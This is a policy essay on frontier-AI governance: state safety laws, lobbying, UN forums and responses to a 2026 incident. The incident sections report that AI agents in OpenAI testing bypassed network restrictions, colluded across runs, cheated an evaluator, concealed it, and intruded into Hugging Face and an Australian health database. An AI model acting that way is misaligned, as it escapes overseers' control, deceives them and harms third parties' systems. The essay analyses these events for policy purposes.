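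| RAISE as passed (New York, June 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Withhold models that pose unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
| RAISE as amended (New York, 2026) | As in SB 53 | Publish and obey a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | As in SB 53 | Framework plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |

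The framework is the core of all three laws. In it, a large developer must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft. Each company sets its own limits, and the state can fine it for breaking them. Companies made similar voluntary promises in Seoul, but without a penalty. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

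### What the bills lost and regained

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. More than 50 organisations supported it, including Anthropic, trade unions, parents' groups and the Future of Life Institute. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

Legislators gave the opponents much of what they wanted. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, who may include outside testers of a company's models.

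State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version that passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. The trade group NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, arguing in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that holding developers liable for misuse was like holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. That comparison does not cover a model that evades control, which is more like a car with faulty brakes.

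Hochul instead proposed replacing the bill with California's text, almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger terms but lost the ban on releasing dangerous models. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

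Illinois then restored the outside audits that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws. Some amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic, and legislators delayed the start date by a year, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk SLG, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

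A governor with a veto can therefore weaken a bill much as a reluctant country can weaken a UN treaty under a consensus rule. But the state negotiations produced laws that companies must obey and that other legislatures could build on. Within ten months of SB 53, two states had set shorter reporting deadlines and one had brought back audits. The summit declarations, by contrast, became weaker over time.

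### The expert report behind SB 53

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani, who proposed that NeurIPS lead scientific consensus on AI policy, helped write it. The group published the report in June 2025, three months before SB 53 passed.

The committee's analysis traces several parts of SB 53 to the report. The experts recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them, and the law also lets members of the public do so. They also argued that the tobacco industry had hidden what it knew about cancer, and that AI companies should have to disclose what they know about risks. The legislature cites the report in the law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). This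 is good evidence of influence, because officials cited the report and its proposals reappeared in a binding law.

The report's own contribution is harder to judge. SB 1047 already included audits and whistleblower protection before the report existed. Legislators then removed the audits, although the experts had stressed independent evaluation. They also kept a revenue threshold, although the experts warned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and risky models. Business groups quoted that warning when they argued against the bill.

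Legislators evidently adopted the parts of the report they could pass. Its main contribution may have been to give Newsom, who had said a law must rest on evidence, a reason to sign the second bill. Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, but none of them was waiting for it to act on a particular bill.

Open letters and the international report played a smaller part. The committee's analysis cites the several hundred experts who had signed the 2023 extinction statement as a reason to pay attention to loss of control, but also notes that experts disagree considerably about the danger. It takes its classification of AI risks from the International AI Safety Report. New York's sponsors quoted the same report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI" in a press release, *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (New York State Senate).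 In another, *Sam Altman is Right* (New York State Senate, 2025), they quoted the OpenAI chief's complaint that "the world is not taking us seriously".

These citations show that consensus work helped people lobbying for bills. Legislative staff had to justify a law against a danger for which there was little direct evidence, and they could point to people legislators might trust. The citations do not show that any legislator voted differently because of them, and SB 53 had already passed the California Senate 37 to 0.

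### Briefing legislators one at a time

The campaign group ControlAI briefs legislators individually and asks them to back its position in public. By its own count, it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and by that December more than 100 publicly supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. No British law on frontier AI had followed by then. In Canada, one employee, Samuel Buteau, assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed the campaign's statement. Advocates credit him with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, though they cannot show what the committees would have done without him.

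Both campaigns drew attention and may have put their issue on the agenda, which is about as far as the open letters got. They also produced lists of signatories, so they combined lobbying with a consensus statement. But these signatories can introduce bills and vote on them, which is the important difference from the open letters.

A conversation may not be much more persuasive than a statement. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. The message about scientific consensus on climate change moved people's own beliefs by a similar amount. Both studies tested members of the public, and a legislator who can ask questions and receive repeated visits may react differently. Still, the state laws had sponsors, drafts and coalitions behind them, so their success is not evidence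 that briefings alone would work.

### Who has the staff

The available figures suggest that research competes with lobbying for staff and money more than statements do. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. His own organisation struggled to find funding.

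Another advocate counts fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend any time on the UN, apart from work on the Global Dialogue. About 500 people work in AI safety governance. If five organisations each assigned two people to the UN full time, that would be ten people, or 2% of the total. These rough figures come from people who want more money for advocacy, but the figures would have to be badly wrong for UN work to be the main thing keeping staff from lobbying.

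The same organisations often work on both consensus statements and direct lobbying. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and supported SB 53, and CeSIA helped organise the red lines call while meeting ministers and working with the EU's AI Office. Statements and UN forums more plausibly displace lobbying by taking up the time of a few prominent scientists. Bengio, for example, cannot testify to a legislature while he is chairing a UN panel meeting, and staff counts do not measure that conflict.

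### Proposals that serve another aim

Lobbyists can also follow Whittlestone's advice to propose policies that serve goals governments already have. One of her examples is using AI to develop vaccines faster, which would appeal to a government interested in growth and could protect people from a pathogen designed with AI. She insists that the benefit besides safety must be genuine, because an advocate who disguises a safety policy as something else loses integrity. The approach may also avoid the damage to credibility that Leicht describes, because it helps officials with their own problems.

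The state laws partly fit this advice. California and Illinois send incident reports to agencies that already handle emergencies and have their own reasons to want early warning. Wiener also presented his second bill as industrial policy, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and the bill calls for a plan for a public computing cluster. But SB 1047 had included the cluster too, so the second bill's lighter duties better explain why Newsom accepted it and not SB 1047.

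The method works only where the two aims overlap. A government that wants protection from cyberattacks will pay for better defences, but this aim gives it no reason to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### The limits of the state laws

A company could comply with all three laws and still release a model that many experts consider dangerous, provided it explained its limits and kept to them. It can also loosen the limits if it publishes a justification within 30 days. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not decide whether the framework is strict enough. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but is not allowed to make payment depend on the result. This is still stronger than the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

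The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Legislators deliberately narrowed California's definition, so a developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The penalties are small for the companies they cover. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold. Under SB 1047, a first offence involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have led to a fine of $100 million.

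The federal government could also override the laws. In May 2025 a US House committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws, and more than 50 New York legislators wrote to the Speaker asking him to remove it (New York State Senate, 2025). The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Illinois passed its law anyway. New York and Illinois also let companies meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, so a strong federal law could replace parts of theirs without a dispute.

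Legislators who sponsor such laws may face well-funded opposition. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It first targeted Bores, who was running for Congress. Companies have little reason to spend that much opposing a nonbinding declaration.

### The same steps for both routes

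The state laws impose binding duties, which no summit declaration or UN text on frontier AI has done. But comparing three lobbying successes with the whole record of the forums overstates how well lobbying works. A fair comparison would include the veto of SB 1047 and the briefings in Britain that had not led to a law. It would also account for California's unusual advantage, which is that so many of the leading developers are there.

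It is less clear whether the laws changed what companies do. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many of its rivals already followed, and New York's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. If so, the laws mainly stop companies from abandoning those practices under competitive pressure, which Anthropic gave as a reason for supporting SB 53. That would count as influence, but it would be visible only when a company wanted to drop a practice and did not. California's emergency office will start publishing yearly summaries of incidents in 2027, without naming the companies, and the first audits in Illinois begin in 2028.

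State laws also cannot do everything that advocates want from an international agreement. California can fine a company that does business there, but it cannot negotiate limits with China or inspect a Chinese data centre. If preventing a catastrophe requires both the United States and China to limit AI development, lobbying in California or Illinois can at most produce rules that American negotiators might later offer to match.

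## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of the groundwork argument

California cannot negotiate with China, and by the summer of 2026 the forums where national governments could negotiate had set no limits on AI development. The forums' defenders had always said that the work would prove useful in a crisis. A crisis came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies, governments and the UN had all responded by the end of September, so each response can be checked for signs of the earlier work.

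### Kingdon's argument and the ozone treaties

Kingdon, whose account of policy windows underlies the groundwork argument, noticed that specialists usually have a solution already and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. He called these people policy entrepreneurs, and he called their years of speeches, papers and failed bills "softening up", because officials find it easier to adopt an idea they have heard many times. On this view, a statement may have been worth making even if nobody acts on it. But a familiar phrase in a later communiqué is weak evidence that an earlier statement helped in this way, since it may show only that somebody remembered the phrase.

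The ozone treaties are the best precedent. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which did not require any country to cut its use of any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments already had a convention they could add protocols to, and a plan to negotiate one. In September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what caused the Antarctic loss, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which bound its members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. But the United States, a leading producer, wanted the cuts, and chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes. AI differs on both points, because the US opposes international rules and nobody sells a safe substitute for a frontier model.

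### Leicht's case against agreement in advance

Before the incidents, Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the conditions for a preventive agreement may never coincide. His example is the naval arms race that continued for four years after the First World War, even though it was very expensive and the case for ending it was obvious. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the US had little need for more ships.

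Leicht saw no such alignment of interests on AI. If American politicians wanted safer AI, they could regulate their own companies without consulting other countries. The US would distrust any process that China led, and both countries guard their models too closely to welcome inspectors. Governments also disagreed about how much AI mattered. When the US planned to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, India and the EU did not fight hard over their places. Leicht took this as a sign that their diplomats did not understand what was at stake.

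Leicht's point about timing is the most damaging to the groundwork argument. Governments will revise their view of AI several times while a treaty is under negotiation, perhaps treating it first as a copyright issue, then as a jobs issue, then as a weapons issue. As the subject becomes more important, ministers and heads of government take over from technical officials, and they have little reason to trust compromises made with other priorities in mind. Leicht says this almost sank the EU's AI Act. If he is right, a crisis gives leaders a reason to start again rather than build on what their officials signed in Seoul.

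Leicht still wants preparation. He expects emergency summits to produce agreements that each address one narrow danger, so he wants short proposals "in the drawer" that leaders can adopt separately at two in the morning. He also wants countries that often broker negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to understand AI beforehand. He warns that hurried diplomacy can go badly wrong, as it did at Versailles in 1919. Like the defenders of the forums, he expects an opportunity for agreement to arise, but he doubts that leaders will turn to standing institutions when it does.

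His list of possible triggers includes people misusing AI for cyberattacks, dangerous systems spreading to rogue actors, an arms race that costs too much, and economic disruption that causes mass migration, but it doesn't include what happened in 2026.

### The attack and the later disclosures

Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

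Another case came to light on 23 September, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database. The agent had got into a portal for Medicare statistics in June, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter that Dean Ball signed. They wanted the world to be able to "pace" the frontier, meaning to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI's reply used the same verb. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

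This is the clearest case of borrowed wording in the episode, but the employees' letter was only two months old. The employees had not repeated the 2023 letter's demand for a pause, perhaps to avoid the ridicule that Mowshowitz says that letter attracted. Their success also makes it harder to treat company employees as a rival explanation to consensus statements, because their letter was itself a consensus statement. Unlike the 2023 texts, it was signed by people who built the systems in question and could hurt their employers by leaving.

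### The UN panel's brief on AI agents

The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the attack on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief is the strongest candidate for a case in which groundwork helped. The United Nations had said in July that the panel would issue such briefs as AI developed, so the panel had members, a mandate and a format before the attack became public. The panel's July report had also warned that agents might not follow instructions. OpenAI's agents were already violating their instructions at the time, though the panel gave no sign of knowing this.

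The panel's own timeline gives an estimate of how much time this saved. The Assembly decided to create the panel in September 2024 and appointed its members 17 months later, in February 2026. If governments had started only in July 2026 and worked at the same pace, the members would have been appointed in December 2027. Instead, the brief came out about two months after the attack.

Governments would have known about the incidents without the panel's work, however. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies and on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which had published its findings in August. The panel added an assessment under the UN's name, by people from 37 countries, for officials who might not trust an American company or nonprofit.

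In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It described methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might adapt, but it made no recommendations and did not predict a severe loss of control.

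The brief also addressed a gap in the panel's July report, which had warned of catastrophe without saying how far experts disagreed. In September the panel wrote that some experts find human extinction plausible, others consider it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. The panel became more explicit about extreme outcomes after an incident gave it more evidence, so at least on this subject, its 40 members did not need to weaken their warning to keep working together.

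### Misaligned agents or a careless company

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's choice of case and to its explanation. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces no rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, the panel shifted the blame from the company to its product by discussing the model's goals.

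Tucker and co-authors also think the panel read too much into what the agents wrote. The panel had explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but it then wrote that agents "willingly" gave up a reward to help the group, and compared their reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. The same criticism would apply to anyone who treats a model's text as a record of its motives.

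Their criticism of the language is fair, and the panel accepted that OpenAI had overlooked basic precautions. But an agent that hides its cheating from an evaluator is harder to control whether or not it intends anything, so better wording would not remove the technical problem. Tucker and colleagues want governments to rely on corporate liability, which they say already justifies action without any contested claim about catastrophe. The panel also discussed liability, and pointed out that a loss could be too large for any single firm to cover. Liability would therefore suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face much better than it would suit a catastrophe.

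The dispute matters for the groundwork argument because Birkland found that a dramatic event leads to policy change more readily when its causes are clear. Two months after the attack, experts who all wanted stricter rules still disagreed about whether its main cause was the agents' training or the company's conduct.

### The leaders' call

On the day the panel published its brief, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, though some reports counted 22 countries. Two of the leaders were from Finland, and another was the president of the European Commission.

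In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in full by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders cited only the recent incidents and the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". They named no earlier declaration, open letter or report, and they did not mention the UN panel. They can hardly have relied on the panel's brief, since they must have agreed their text before the brief came out.

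Their requests for testing, independent evaluation and capability thresholds echo the Seoul summit, where nine of the 20 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. But Finland and Norway did not sign it, and by 2026 these ideas were so common that the drafters could have found them in a company's safety framework or a state law instead.

The leaders also asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms", which is the groundwork argument, but they did not choose a mechanism. According to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. Britain has since promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency.

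### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a meeting on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

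*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists the four speakers a French official announced in advance, in order: Bengio of the UN panel, Sam Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio did not need the panel to get a place on the programme, since he had addressed the Council a year earlier, before the panel had any members.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. Amodei now told 15 governments that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", which is close to what the statement said. This fits Hendrycks's hope that the statement would make such fears easier to express. It is weak evidence, though, because France had an obvious reason to invite the heads of the leading companies whether or not they had signed.

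Altman asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check each other's compliance. This is the kind of proposal Leicht wanted prepared in advance, but it came from a company's chief executive. The ban would be easy to accept because most countries have already given up biological weapons by treaty, but verification would be new and difficult.

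RMF24 reports that the meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the US, said that fast progress was no reason to hold AI back with new global structures. He wanted governments to develop their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

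### Washington and Beijing

Two days later the US agreed to cooperate with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly the same, except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. Trump dislikes that term and has renamed the technology. The quoted passages mention no UN body, summit declaration or scientific report.

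In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about their differences. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and Xinhua's account, in which Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control.

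Leicht's predictions mostly held up. He had predicted narrow, reactive agreements between leaders, and thought the US would be interested only in bilateral deals. He was less accurate in saying that the US wanted nothing from other countries on AI itself, since it now wants warnings from China. The dialogue does not yet limit what either country builds.

The best case for the earlier work rests on the officials who will carry out the agreement. If the US and China do compare testing methods, the Americans will need people who know how to test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the American safety institute around the time of Bletchley, has them. If the dialogue uses them, an institution from the summit period will be doing work that the summits never managed to arrange between the US and China.

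### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Illinois law already required outside audits, but the idea is too common to show that anyone borrowed it. The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 are a more telling precedent for the accord's form, and they came before any summit, panel or state law. Three years later, after a real attack, the US government again accepted voluntary commitments.

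### Following one proposal

Nearly everyone who responded to the incidents wanted some form of incident reporting, which makes it the best single idea to follow.

| Date | Who | What they asked for or adopted | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California | Reports to the state within 15 days | Yes |
| July 2026 | UN panel | Reporting as one of several safeguards | No |
| 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | No |
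| 23 September 2026 | Bengio | A common definition and a shared mechanism | No |
| 23 September 2026 | Altman | Rapid reporting and classification, with secure channels for threats | No |
| 23 September 2026 | Amodei | An international reporting mechanism | No |
| 25 September 2026 | US and China | A channel between the two governments | No |
| By November 2026 | House Democrats | Reports to Congress within 48 hours, from five companies | No |

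The idea was well developed by the time of the attack, but hardly anyone had worked on it internationally. California already had a definition, a deadline and a fine. Bengio was still asking for a definition that countries could share when he spoke at the Security Council a year later. Governments that want one could start from the state laws, though they would have to widen California's definition.

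People could also easily think of incident reporting without help from AI safety advocates, and ministers who had never heard of Bletchley might have asked for it. Airlines and hospitals report incidents, and Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cited aviation and medicine as models in the panel's press release.

### What the incidents explain

The rival explanation is that the incidents, and the company leaders and employees who spoke up about them, would have produced the same responses without any earlier statements or forums. The timing supports this. In February 2026, governments had the latest International AI Safety Report and still left risk out of the New Delhi declaration. Seven months later, several of the same governments were asking for capability thresholds and independent evaluation. Expert warnings were available both times, but the attack on Hugging Face had happened in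 between.

Albanese's case supports the same conclusion. He signed the leaders' call two days before he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government database. If he already knew about the intrusion when he signed, he had little need for a scientific panel to persuade him.

But an incident can explain why leaders acted without explaining why they asked for a particular policy. Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face implies that an international institution should convene governments when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Someone must have had that idea beforehand, and it could plausibly have come from the summits or from the companies' own safety frameworks. A draft history or an interview with the Finnish and Norwegian officials who wrote the text could settle where it came from, and either would be better evidence than any comparison of phrases.

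The UN panel's brief is the only response that could not have appeared so soon without earlier work, but it came from a forum. The groundwork argument depends on governments using what the forum produced, since only they can turn it into rules, and the visible uses are modest. Guterres, who can draw attention to the brief, supported it on the day it came out, and dpa-AFX reports that he also encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

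### From five speeches to 128

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations mentioned it, according to UN figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Before the 2026 session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

This is an enormous increase in attention, and defenders can fairly say that a subject raised by two thirds of speakers is no longer marginal at the UN. Who caused the increase is much less clear, because ChatGPT came out two months after the 2022 session and attention would have risen without any open letters. The speeches were also about different things. The UN identified control, accountability and fair access as the main themes, and a government that wants cheaper access to AI may oppose rules favoured by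 a government worried about control.

Kratsios warned the Security Council in the same week that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning is better evidence of what limits the forums than of their influence. The number of speakers rose to 128, but the US, the most important government, did not change its position. One could argue that the US would not need to guard against powerless forums, but objecting in a speech takes little effort, and Kratsios had been saying much the same for a year.

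In private talks, the US accepted from China something close to what others were requesting in public. So it objects more to being bound by a universal body than to sharing information about dangerous systems. Advocates could learn from that, although a channel between two governments gives the other 191 UN members no warning.

### What survived the change of government in 2025

The groundwork argument also implies that prepared work will survive an unfriendly government until a better one can use it. The change of US administration in 2025 was a small test of this. Biden's executive order did not survive, but the institute that tests models did. A new government can easily revoke an order, but it may find an institute's staff and skills useful for its own purposes.

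Leicht writes, however, that the US government nearly closed the institute by accident. The institute also kept going under officials who rejected the safety agenda it was founded to serve, so its existence alone does not show that its original purpose survived.

### What the elections of November 2026 changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, 2026, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but he thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Voters also approved dozens of local measures against data centres, though the Cato Institute's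 *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only regulate where companies can build.

The result gives advocates a friendlier Congress, but passing a law still won't be easy. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim's early count had Democrats winning as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to pass a contested bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

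The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore predicts that investigations will come before legislation. It also predicts that Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois should continue to set the minimum that companies must meet. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would write the standards. Her plan fits Kingdon's account well, since there is a new majority, a recent crisis and an agency that already has the staff.

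The people moving to Washington come from the campaigns for state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's, both won seats in the House with help from Public First, a political fund that Amodei and other safety advocates support. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, lost his primary in June after a rival network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Wiener is what Kingdon would call a policy entrepreneur. He lost one bill, passed a weaker one, and will be in Congress when the subject comes up again. No one from the UN process has a comparable position in American politics.

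### Whether Democrats would accept outside rules

In his essay on middle powers, Leicht doubted that even a Democratic administration would welcome foreign attempts to constrain American AI companies. The November results do not contradict this view. The main proposals that The National Law Review describes are all domestic, and none depends on a treaty or a UN body. Democrats may want much stricter rules for AI companies but still want to write those rules themselves.

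*Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, is more hopeful. It argues that Congress could attach conditions to spending and defence bills to push the White House towards talks with China on verifiable red lines, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command. Congress has that power. But the White House was already talking to China, so the pressure would have to change what the talks cover, and Trump could veto any bill with such conditions.

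Congress cannot negotiate a treaty. Trump will conduct American diplomacy until January 2029, and any treaty would then need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. This makes it hard to set a deadline for testing the groundwork argument. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the Antarctic ozone loss was reported. Twenty-eight months after the attack on Hugging Face is November 2028, two months before a new president could take office. Defenders who expect AI to follow the ozone precedent must either expect Trump to sign a binding agreement or explain in advance why an AI agreement should take longer.
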